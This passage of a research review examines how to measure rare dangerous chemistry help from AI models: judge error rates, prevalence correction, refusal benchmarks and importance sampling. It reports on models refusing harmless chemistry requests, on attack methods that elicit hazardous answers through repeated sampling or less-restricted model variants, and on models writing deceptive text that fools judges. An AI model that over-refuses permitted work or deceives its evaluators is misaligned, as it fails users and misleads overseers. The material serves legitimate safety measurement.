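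The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical scores. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.79), but its scores averaged 60 out of 100, compared with 42 for the experts. The gap was smallest for the answers the experts considered most harmful.

Judges can also understate danger. The experts scored 50 conversations in which an automated attacker kept pressing a model for hazardous information, with higher scores meaning a safer model. The judge's scores averaged 82.5 and the experts' averaged 58.7, so the judge was far too lenient. Its errors were largest in the conversations that the experts considered least safe.

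Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. Even the rankings of answer content are uncertain, because five other judges agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini on individual answers (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.58). GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from OpenAI's models about eight points higher than the other judges did, a much larger gap than for other companies' models. The questions came from published tests of hazardous knowledge, laboratory safety and laboratory protocols, so the experts probably rarely graded a full procedure for a weapon.

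The judge's scores agree better with experts' scores when researchers average over many answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, two researchers with chemistry expertise rated models' predictive reasoning in 60 written traces. The judge's average score for each model correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.92. On single traces the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.72, but the two experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.65. The judge was about as good as a second expert, which is respectable but doesn't help much when the result depends on a handful of answers.

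Judges do better still on easier tasks. *ChemExplain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.92 to 0.95 (Gwet's AC2) between experts and three judges that screened benign chemistry questions for quality. This statistic is designed to stay stable when most items get the same rating, so a high value does not show that a judge can spot a rare exception. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A synthesis procedure is probably more like the unsafe advice, because its danger lies in technical details rather than tone.

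### Why rare behaviour is hard on judges

Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is dangerous and a judge labels ten million answers. The judge flags 90% of the dangerous answers (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate), so it correctly passes 99.9% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
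| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The judge catches 90 of the 100 dangerous answers, but under 1% of the answers it flags are dangerous. A developer who reported the share of flagged answers as the rate of dangerous answers would overestimate that rate by a factor of about 100. Yet the judge labels 99.9% of all answers correctly, which would look excellent in a validation study.

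For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about nine in a million. To show that a judge is this good, people would have to check about 330,000 harmless answers without finding a false positive, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean safety tests. A set of 1,361 labelled answers, like the one Souly and colleagues collected, could at best show that the rate is below about 0.2%.

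The bias depends on how common the behaviour is. The flagged rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below a certain threshold, and understates it above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold as the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of dangerous answers missed. For the judge in this example, it is about 1%.

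*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench and up to 10,000 attempts per request with the most intensive method. People then labelled 6,642 answers that the small StrongREJECT model had flagged as harmful and found 5,205 of them harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its other data fit the counts.) In one comparison, the method that makes thousands of attempts appeared to be the best attack before correction for false alarms and was the worst afterwards.

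The 22% doesn't apply directly to the hits that Angell and colleagues found with the same judge, because they used no attacks and because a request with dozens of flagged answers probably has at least one real hit. Requests with only one or two flagged answers are more likely to be false positives.

The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance on these data. They would do better on a model's full output, which is mostly obvious refusals that any judge would label correctly. The test left those out because it included only answers that the StrongREJECT model had already flagged. Nobody labelled the answers that the StrongREJECT model did not flag, so the test cannot show how many dangerous answers that model missed.

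Researchers can avoid using judges by measuring the probability of one fixed output, as Jones and colleagues do for some of their forecasts, but then they learn only about that output.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can in principle work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged answers are the dangerous ones that the judge catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

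$$f = r\,s_e+(1-r)(1-s_p)$$

Here $f$ is the flagged rate, $r$ the true rate, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. Solving for $r$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$r=\frac{f+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.1009%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0009%, and dividing that by 0.899 gives 0.001%, the true rate of one in 100,000.

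The corrected estimate is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the researchers think the false-positive rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the estimate is about 12 in 100,000, or 12 times the true rate. If they think it is 0.11%, the estimate is below zero. An error in the sensitivity is much less serious, since believing it to be 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate by only about an eighth.

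Lee and colleagues recommend reporting an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge as well as about the test. In its simplest form, the standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{s_e+s_p-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-r)^2\frac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0}+r^2\frac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers in the test, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous answers that people have labelled to measure the judge's errors. With 10,000 labelled harmless answers, the second term dominates, and the 95% interval in the example runs from zero to about 70 in 100,000. This is honest but nearly useless. To reduce that term's contribution to about one in 100,000, people would have to label some ten million harmless answers, as many as in the whole test.

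Even if the researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, they could not reliably count the dangerous answers. The number of false alarms, about 10,000, varies by chance from one test to the next, typically by about its square root, or 100. That variation is as large as the number of dangerous answers.

The correction works much better for common behaviour. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and only 70% specificity flags 60% of a very large set of answers. The corrected rate is 50%. If people have labelled 100 harmless and 100 dangerous answers to measure the judge's errors, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 59%.

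Studies in other fields show how correcting for a judge's errors can fail under worse conditions. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judge's specificity on one set of films from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated transaction systems, a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover defects from zero flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%. A reported zero may therefore mean only that the judge is too crude to detect the behaviour.

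Measuring a judge's errors on one model and reusing them for another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying one correction to both models can reverse which one looks better. Fiedler recommends checking this quality score before trusting any correction, but a good score is not enough for rare behaviour, since the correction still fails in the example, where the judge scores 0.899.

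### Reviewing the flagged answers

A better approach is to have people read the answers the judge flagged and count the false alarms directly, rather than rely on an uncertain estimate. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer for five opinions. At that price, reviewing the 10,090 flagged answers would cost about $18,500 and reviewing all ten million would cost $18 million, though chemists would charge more.

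Researchers can save most of that money by checking a random sample of the flagged answers. In a sample of 1,000, they can expect to find about nine dangerous answers, which would give a 95% interval of about 40 to 170 for the number of dangerous answers among all those flagged. That is far more precise than the estimate from the correction formula with 10,000 labels on harmless answers.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add about 100 false hits to the 90 real ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 95% agreement in a check of 90 labels from hired workers. That rate is good for ordinary purposes but might leave hundreds of false hits here. The practical solution is to have ordinary reviewers discard the obvious false alarms and chemists read the few hundred answers that remain.

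A second automated judge is a cheaper way to reduce the number of flags, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge was right as little as 17% of the time when all the others mislabelled an answer. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 real hits and only about ten false alarms would remain. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

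The paper instead suggests collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting the request as a success. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers give a 91% chance that at least one is truly dangerous. The chance is lower if something about the request misleads the judge every time. The paper also multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of flags that are right. That share applies only where it was measured, because it depends on the true rate of dangerous answers. In the worked example, under 1% of the judge's flags are right when one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, compared with about 90% when one in 100 is.

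None of this finds the ten dangerous answers that the judge missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged answers would have only about a 1% chance of including one, and finding none would still leave room for up to 3,000 in the whole set. Researchers can do somewhat better by dividing the answers into bands according to the judge's score and sampling more heavily from the higher bands, including those just below the cut-off. The estimated number of dangerous answers is then

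$$\hat D=\sum_k N_k\,\frac{d_k}{m_k}$$

where band $k$ contains $N_k$ answers, of which people labelled $m_k$ and found $d_k$ dangerous. This helps if the judge gives the answers it misses middling scores. If it gives them zero, as it does to anything it takes for a refusal, they remain practically invisible, and the reviewed count is only a lower limit.

### Fluent but wrong chemistry

An answer can also be a real attempt at a dangerous synthesis that would fail in a laboratory, and most instruments count such an answer as dangerous. The *SafeMol* rubric does so by design, and the people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model attempted to comply, not whether its information was accurate. The StrongREJECT judge rates how convincing an answer is, but a wrong procedure can convince a reader who doesn't know the chemistry.

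A model judge may well accept procedures that a chemist would reject, because models can be poor at predicting whether a reaction will work. Wang and colleagues found that most models outside the Claude family were too optimistic about real reactions. No model did significantly better than chance at picking which of two catalysts had led to a successful reaction, although that test had only 95 pairs.

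Answers are probably wrong most often when someone has used an attack to get them. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so any change in the quality of its answers came from a loss of ability. The attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. These tests didn't measure how often answers are wrong when someone gets them by trying a plainly worded request many times.

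Some models may even write bad answers that fool judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive text that only sounds harmful.

Whether an answer with wrong chemistry should count as dangerous depends on what the researchers want to know. A test of refusal training should count it, because the model failed to refuse and might get the chemistry right next time. In an estimate of harm, it should count for much less. If only one attempt in five is correct, counting them all overstates the number of usable answers fivefold. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the hundredfold error from unreviewed flags.

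Once reviewers have reduced ten million answers to about 90, chemists can grade each one for correctness with little extra work. They have to grade by reading the answers, since nobody should carry out the synthesis to check. A procedure that looks right to an expert can still fail, and a skilled reader might be able to fix one that looks wrong. The most informative report would therefore give both the number of real attempts and the number that chemists think would work.

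## Tests that ask models for hazardous syntheses

The most direct way to measure dangerous help is to ask models for hazardous syntheses and count how often they answer. Most of these tests collect only one answer to each request, so they can't detect very rare failures, but they do show when failures are common, as they are for several current models.

The fullest recent evidence for chemistry comes from SynthRefusal, the refusal part of Wang and colleagues' August 2026 test suite.

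### How SynthRefusal works

The main set has 282 target molecules: 50 benign ones, 50 substances banned in sport, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 drugs from Schedules I to IV of the US controlled-substance list, and 50 chemical-warfare agents. For each controlled molecule, the researchers recorded which authority lists it and in which document. They asked for each molecule in up to four ways, naming it differently each time. They also ran ten of the eleven models at three levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

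A second set has 201 designer drugs from Wikipedia's list, in eleven pharmacological classes. Most are chemical relatives of controlled substances. The set tests whether a model can recognise problematic molecules that are less familiar than the well-known drugs and weapons.

Wang and colleagues sort every response into one of five classes. The model may refuse without revealing anything (a clean refusal), reveal some chemistry before it refuses or a filter stops it (a partial disclosure), or attempt the synthesis (a produced answer). In the other two classes, the model either says it can't identify the requested molecule or confidently answers for the wrong one.

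The refusal rate uses only the first two classes:

$$r=\frac{\text{clean refusals}}{\text{clean refusals}+\text{produced answers}}$$

### Results for chemical-warfare agents

The table gives results for nine of the models at high reasoning effort, averaged over the ways of naming a target. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran only at its default setting. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

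| Model | Clean refusal, warfare agents | Partial disclosure, warfare agents | Any relevant chemistry, warfare agents | Clean refusal, benign molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 1% | about 1% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 4% | about 6% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 11% | about 14% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 8% | about 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 10% | about 25% | 0% |
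| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 4% | about 37% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47% | 1% | about 53% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 0% | about 87% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 0% | about 99% | 0% |

These requests were direct, with no elaborate attack. Muse Spark 1.1, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 rarely answered, so measuring their failure rates requires methods for rare behaviour. Opus 5 answered about a third of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly always, so an ordinary test with a few hundred requests is enough for them.

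The spread between models also limits how much one company can reduce the danger by making its own model refuse more reliably. If the company cuts its model's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a person who wants an attempted answer can still get one from a different company's model on the first try. The cut still affects how much the company's own model adds to the danger, which matters most if that model is better at chemistry than the permissive ones.

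More reasoning effort usually makes models refuse more. Opus 5 refused 53% of requests for warfare agents at low effort and 66% at high effort. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's average refusal rate across the five controlled classes fell from 69% to 64%. Refusal rates also depend on how a request names its target. A single refusal rate therefore describes a model under particular settings, which a user can often choose.

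### What the refusal rate leaves out

Because the refusal rate excludes partial disclosures, a high rate doesn't mean that the model revealed nothing the rest of the time. Let $d$ be the share of partial disclosures among responses where the model identified the target. The remaining $1-d$ are clean refusals or produced answers, and a share $r$ of those are refusals. The share of responses that reveal at least some relevant chemistry is then

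$$1-r(1-d)$$

For GPT-5.5 on warfare agents, this is $1-0.97\times0.89$, or about 14%, compared with the 3% one might infer from its refusal rate. The result is approximate because both published rates are averages over the ways of naming a target.

Among the six classes at high effort, partial disclosures were most common for GPT-5.6 Sol on poisons. Its refusal rate there was 54%, but only about 31% of its responses were clean refusals. Another 43% were partial disclosures and about 26% were full answers, so more than two thirds revealed something.

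Wang and colleagues count both general concepts and usable steps as partial disclosures, and they don't report how many responses fall into each group. If most partial disclosures give only a sentence of background, GPT-5.5's rate of dangerous help is closer to 3% than to 14%.

Leaving out partial disclosures can reverse a trend, making a model look more cautious when it is answering more requests in full. From low to high effort, Fable 5's clean refusals of benign molecules rose from 26% to 39%, while its partial disclosures on these molecules fell from 32% to 5%. By the same calculation, the share of benign requests it answered in full rose from about 50% to 58%.

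The rate also excludes responses where the model fails to identify the target or answers for the wrong molecule. This suits a measure of willingness, since such responses don't show that the model would help make the actual target. But they also give the person nothing useful, so a model that often mistakes its target is less dangerous than its refusal rate implies.

### How many answers per target

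Wang and colleagues don't state how many answers they drew for each target, but their results for designer drugs suggest one per target at each setting. Some groups in that set contain only three molecules, and their refusal rates are all 0, 33, 50, 67 or 100%. With several answers per molecule, values in between would almost certainly appear.

If that holds for the main set too, each model gave about 200 answers on warfare agents at each effort level, from 50 molecules named in four ways. The difference between 98% and 97% is then only a couple of answers, too few to rank Fable 5 above GPT-5.5, but the difference between 97% and 66% is far too large to be chance.

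Muse Spark's 100% score on 200 answers is compatible with a failure rate of one in 100 or one in a million. By the 3/n rule, 200 independent requests without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5%. These requests aren't independent, because a model that would answer about a given molecule may do so however the request names it. If only the 50 molecules count as separate trials, the bound is about 6%.

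One answer per target also can't show whether Opus 5, which didn't answer 66% of the requests, answers every request about a third of the time or always answers the same requests, about a third of them. Asking again would help only in the first case.

Excluding some responses makes the samples even smaller. For one class of 11 designer drugs, Fable 5's refusal rate at high effort is 29%. With one response per molecule, the only possible fraction that rounds to 29% is two out of seven, so the rate must exclude four of the 11 responses.

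### Whether the answers would work

Wang and colleagues warn that nobody verified any of the chemistry the models produced in SynthRefusal. They also don't state who or what sorted the responses into the five classes, so the error rate of that step is unknown. An error of a few percentage points would hardly matter for Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it could account for all the failures recorded for Fable 5.

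The suite's test of predicting reaction outcomes gives some reason to doubt the models' answers. A simple statistical baseline beat every model in seven of eight classes. The best average score among the models was 65%, from Opus 5, compared with 76% for the baseline. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that refused least, scored 50%, the same as guessing. Longer reasoning didn't help, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge of how such reactions behave rather than reasoning time.

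The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers trained the baseline on their own laboratory's data and gave the models no examples. A model that scores poorly may still be able to repeat a published synthesis.

The models are much better at simpler tasks. On 800 questions about the properties of single molecules, such as their weight or number of rings, the best models scored above 90%. So a permissive model can sound competent because it is competent at the parts of chemistry that are easiest to check.

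Onepot AI, the source of these results, has a commercial interest. It sells chemistry automation and uses language models in its work, and the paper describes refusals as a possible "nontrivial barrier" for chemists. The paper also concludes that progress will require private experimental data, which the company has. The benchmark is proprietary, so it is harder for others to check. The commercial interest is a reason for caution about the choice of benign molecules and how the paper weighs excessive refusal, but it is hard to see how that interest could produce a gap between 1% and 100% on warfare agents.

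### A benchmark built around explosives

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 earlier models on 3,000 requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields. The chemistry requests are about explosive devices and were developed from substances that a fire-safety standard rates highest for both flammability and instability. The chemistry results are therefore mostly about explosives and hardly at all about poisons or warfare agents. Requests to make controlled drugs are in a separate pharmacology set.

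GPT-4o-mini wrote new variations on the initial requests. The researchers then gave each variation to three small models with weak safety training and dropped any variation that none of them answered harmfully. This filter removes requests that are too obscure or too obviously forbidden to be informative. Every remaining request drew a harmful answer from at least one model, so failure rates are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

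GPT-5 labelled each answer as a policy violation or not. Jiang and colleagues report that its labels matched human labels better than those of other automated judges. On the chemistry requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on had the lowest violation rate, 10.8%. GPT-5 had 12.2%, Claude Opus 4.1 12.8%, GPT-4.1 31.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.2% and DeepSeek-R1 83.4%. GPT-5 judged its own answers, which could have lowered its measured rate. ChemDFM, a model specialised for chemistry, had 45.4%, so the specialisation had not made it especially safe.

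Most models did worse on pharmacology than on chemistry. GPT-4.1's violation rate was 31.4% on chemistry and 85.0% on pharmacology, and GPT-5's was 12.2% and 41.8%. The chemistry results alone give a much better impression of how these models handle requests for illegal syntheses than both sets of results together.

Jiang and colleagues contrast GPT-4.1's rate of 50.3% across all six fields with a rate as low as zero on AdvBench, an older set of plainly worded harmful requests. They take this as evidence that safety training fails when a request needs scientific knowledge. That may be right, but the two figures come from different automated judges as well as different requests, so the change of judge could explain some of the gap.

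### The same models on two sets of questions

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, offers a better comparison. It tested the same models on two sets of hazardous chemistry requests, with one answer per request from each model. The sets were a 600-request version of the chemistry part of SoSBench and HarmfulQA, which has 454 questions that models are supposed to refuse.

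The original SoSBench study tested several of the same models, so we can compare the effect of the questions with the effect of having another team run and grade the test. For that study, the table gives the share of answers that the judge did not label as violations.

| Model | SoSBench chemistry, original study: no violation | SoSBench chemistry, Shanghai: refused | HarmfulQA chemistry, Shanghai: refused |
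|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 76% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 74% | 83% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 57% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 48% | 3% |

On SoSBench, the two teams' results differ by 2 to 11 percentage points. In every row, the refusal rate is higher than the share of answers without a violation. It should normally be lower, since refusals don't usually count as violations and some harmless answers are not refusals. The teams must have graded answers differently, or used different versions of the requests or different model settings. They still broadly agree on which models are safer.

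Changing the questions has a much larger effect. In the same study, under the same settings, GPT-4o refused 76% of the SoSBench requests and 10% of the HarmfulQA questions.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats the low refusal rates on HarmfulQA as a critical safety failure. The rates could also be low because many of the questions aren't very dangerous, or don't look it. GPT-4o refused 93% of the biology questions from the same source, so it does refuse when it detects a hazard. Much weaker safety training in chemistry could also explain the low rates, but GPT-4o's 76% on SoSBench is evidence against that. Refusal rates alone can't settle this, and someone would have to read the questions and judge how much harm an answer to each could do.

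The models in these two studies are from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The tests differ too much to establish whether newer models have improved. GPT-5 violated policy on 12% of the SoSBench chemistry requests. In SynthRefusal, GPT-5.5 had a clean refusal rate of 97% on explosives, but 18% of its responses were partial disclosures, so about 20% revealed some relevant chemistry. Whether GPT-5.5 looks better or worse than GPT-5 depends on how the SoSBench judge would have labelled those partial disclosures.

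### Filters and developers' own figures

Tests of commercial models also differ in whether they include the filters around the model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which compares models on requests that they handle differently, finds that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests than other models and attributes this to Anthropic's classifiers. On chemistry, OpenAI's models gave more outright refusals. A company with a filter for one field can therefore look very cautious in that field and ordinary in another, even if it trained its model the same way for both.

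Studies also differ in how they count filtered responses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, counts empty and filtered responses as refusals. SynthRefusal counts a response as a partial disclosure, not a refusal, if a filter cuts it off after some chemistry has appeared.

When refusals come from a filter, they apply only to people who use the model through that filter. OpenAI deliberately lowered the guardrails on GPT-Rosalind and instead restricts who can use it. In SynthRefusal, GPT-Rosalind refused 33% of requests for warfare agents, compared with 97% for GPT-5.5.

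Developers publish their own refusal rates in the system cards or model cards released with their models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests, and 0.01 to 0.02 when the user also tried to defeat the refusal training. These requests cover many kinds of harm, so the rate is not specific to chemistry. A rate that rounds to 0.00 could be as high as 0.5%, or one answer in 200.

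The same card gives a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out malicious tasks with software tools. So a model that almost never complies in conversation may comply quite often in a different setting. The AgentHarm tasks include crimes such as fraud, so the rate doesn't show how the model would respond to a chemistry task involving software tools.

xAI tests its input filter separately. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes an internal set of single-message prompts that seek restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Reporting the filter and the model separately is good practice, because it shows which of them is doing the work. But the prompts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they are easy or hard.

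That is a serious gap, because the results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Jiang and colleagues found that an earlier xAI model, Grok-3, violated policy on 63.8% of their chemistry requests. xAI may have improved its models a great deal since then, or its own test requests may be much easier to refuse. An independent test of Grok 4.20 on a fixed set of chemistry requests would show how much each contributes to the difference.

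### The cost to legitimate chemistry

A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing every request. Muse Spark 1.1 nearly does this, refusing 96% of requests for benign molecules, which makes it almost useless to a chemist planning a synthesis.

To penalise both extremes, Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of request in one index. Let $c$ be the share of benign requests that a model answers and $q$ its average refusal rate over the controlled classes. The index is their geometric mean:

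$$A=\sqrt{c\,q}$$

If either number is close to zero, so is the index. Muse Spark refuses nearly every controlled target but scores only about 23%, because it answers only about 5% of benign requests in the version of the test that the index uses. DeepSeek V4 Flash answers everything and scores close to zero. GPT-5.5 has the highest index, about 85%, just ahead of Fable 5 at 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score about 75%.

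The index is a reasonable measure of whether a model can tell the classes apart, but a poor measure of danger. A model that refused half of all requests at random would score 50%. Muse Spark scores lower than that, although it is clearly the safest of these models if chemical weapons are the only concern. The index also gives all five controlled classes equal weight, so help with a medicine banned in sport lowers the score as much as help with a nerve agent.

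On designer drugs, Fable 5 leads with about 80% and GPT-5.5 falls to about 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 recognises famous molecules without really understanding which ones are harmful. Part of the drop occurs because three of the eleven classes consist of enhancement compounds that are not themselves scheduled, and the index counts answering questions about them as a mistake. GPT-5.5's average refusal rate at high effort is about 56% over all eleven classes and about 69% without those three. Even the higher rate is well below its 97% for scheduled drugs, so Wang and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for much of the difference.

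Fable 5's caution leads it to refuse many harmless requests. It refused 39% of benign syntheses, and of 800 harmless questions about molecular properties, it refused 75 at high effort and 38 at low effort. But it revealed relevant chemistry in only about 6% of its responses on warfare agents, compared with about 14% for GPT-5.5.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests a service receives. Suppose, for illustration, that it receives 10,000 requests for benign molecules for every request for a warfare agent. If partial disclosures count as interruptions, Fable 5 would fail to complete about 4,200 of the benign requests and GPT-5.5 about 1,700. Fable 5 would therefore interrupt 2,500 more benign requests and make 0.08 fewer disclosures on average, or about 30,000 extra interruptions for each disclosure prevented. A company might accept that ratio for chemical weapons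 but find it absurd for sports drugs, which is a good reason to set different thresholds for different classes.

A single refusal rate on a mixed set of questions can't show such a trade-off. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 prompts to four older models. Most were about controlled substances, but some were about industrial chemicals and plastic recycling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5-turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. Some of the prompts had legitimate uses, so neither 73% nor zero is obviously the better result.

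SynthRefusal separates harmful from harmless requests by molecule, so it leaves out legitimate requests about dangerous substances, which are also common. A chemist may, for instance, want to predict such a substance's properties. *SafeMol* covers this case with a benchmark of 3,702 examples built from safe molecules and 618 hazardous ones. Some examples are harmful requests about hazardous molecules, and others are legitimate tasks involving hazardous molecules that a model should complete. A model that refuses whenever a dangerous substance is named will do badly on this benchmark, even if it would do well on SynthRefusal.

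## Measuring very small probabilities for a single query

Sampling one answer per query can show that a model gives dangerous help a third of the time, but not that it does so once in 10,000 times. To measure a probability that small, researchers either sample a very large number of answers to the same query or use a statistical method that needs fewer.

### Brute force

The simplest method is repeated sampling. Researchers draw $n$ answers to a query, count the ones that the judge labels dangerous, and divide by $n$. If the elicitation probability is $p$, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

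$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The expected number of dangerous answers is $np$, and estimating $p$ to within about 10% takes about 100 of them. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that means sampling a million answers to a single query. Estimating it to within a factor of two takes only about ten dangerous answers, or 100,000 answers in all. That is good enough for most purposes, since the other parts of a risk estimate are even less certain.

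Angell and colleagues used this method on 313 harmful queries, collecting almost 16 million answers in total. The table gives, for each of the five models, the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
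| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model looks safer can depend on how many answers are sampled per query. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 answers per query. Llama probably has fewer queries that it answers harmfully fairly often, and more that it answers harmfully once in several thousand tries. It would then be safer than Qwen for people who ask once but less safe for people who keep asking. The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the later answers as harmful.

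Angell and colleagues don't report how many of the 313 queries concern chemistry. They print ten in full in an appendix, mostly about things like fraud, fake reviews and spying. One is about poisoning an animal with household products, and none asks for a synthesis. The results are good evidence that models still have a small probability of helping with harmful queries after refusal training, but they don't show how large that probability is for chemistry queries.

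### Importance sampling

Brute force is wasteful because nearly all the answers are refusals. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing answers from a variant of the model altered to refuse less often. Researchers give each dangerous answer a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. They then add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

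Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the variant gives it, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge labels the answer dangerous and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the variant. With $k$ such answers, the estimate is therefore

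$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

It is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every dangerous answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, the variant does so half the time, and every dangerous answer is 5,000 times as likely from the variant as from the original. Each dangerous answer then has a weight of 0.0002. Among 1,000 answers from the variant, about 500 will be dangerous. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3%. Sampling from the original model directly would take about ten million answers to reach the same error.

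In practice the saving is far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the ideal case. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reported saving is smaller partly because real weights are very unequal, and partly because the study compared 500 or 1,000 answers from the variant with 10,000 from the original, a comparison that could hardly have shown a saving above 20.

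### Why the choice of variant matters

The best variant would give only dangerous answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal $p$. Nobody can build this variant, so researchers choose one that often gives dangerous answers but still resembles the original.

A variant that fails in different ways from the original gives bad estimates. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer bluntly in one of every 100,000 responses and with warnings in nine of every 100,000, so $p$ is one in 10,000. The variant gives the dangerous answer bluntly half the time and with warnings only once in 1,000 responses. A blunt answer then has a weight of 0.00002, and one with warnings has a weight of 0.09.

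With 500 answers from the variant, there is a 61% chance that none has the warnings. The estimate is then about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. If exactly one has them, the estimate is about 19 in 100,000, nearly twice the true value. The method is still correct on average, but most runs would make the probability look lower than it is.

The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, would not appear in those runs. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it is low when a few answers carry most of the weight. If all 250 or so dangerous answers are blunt, they have equal weights and the effective sample size is about 250, which makes the estimate look reliable.

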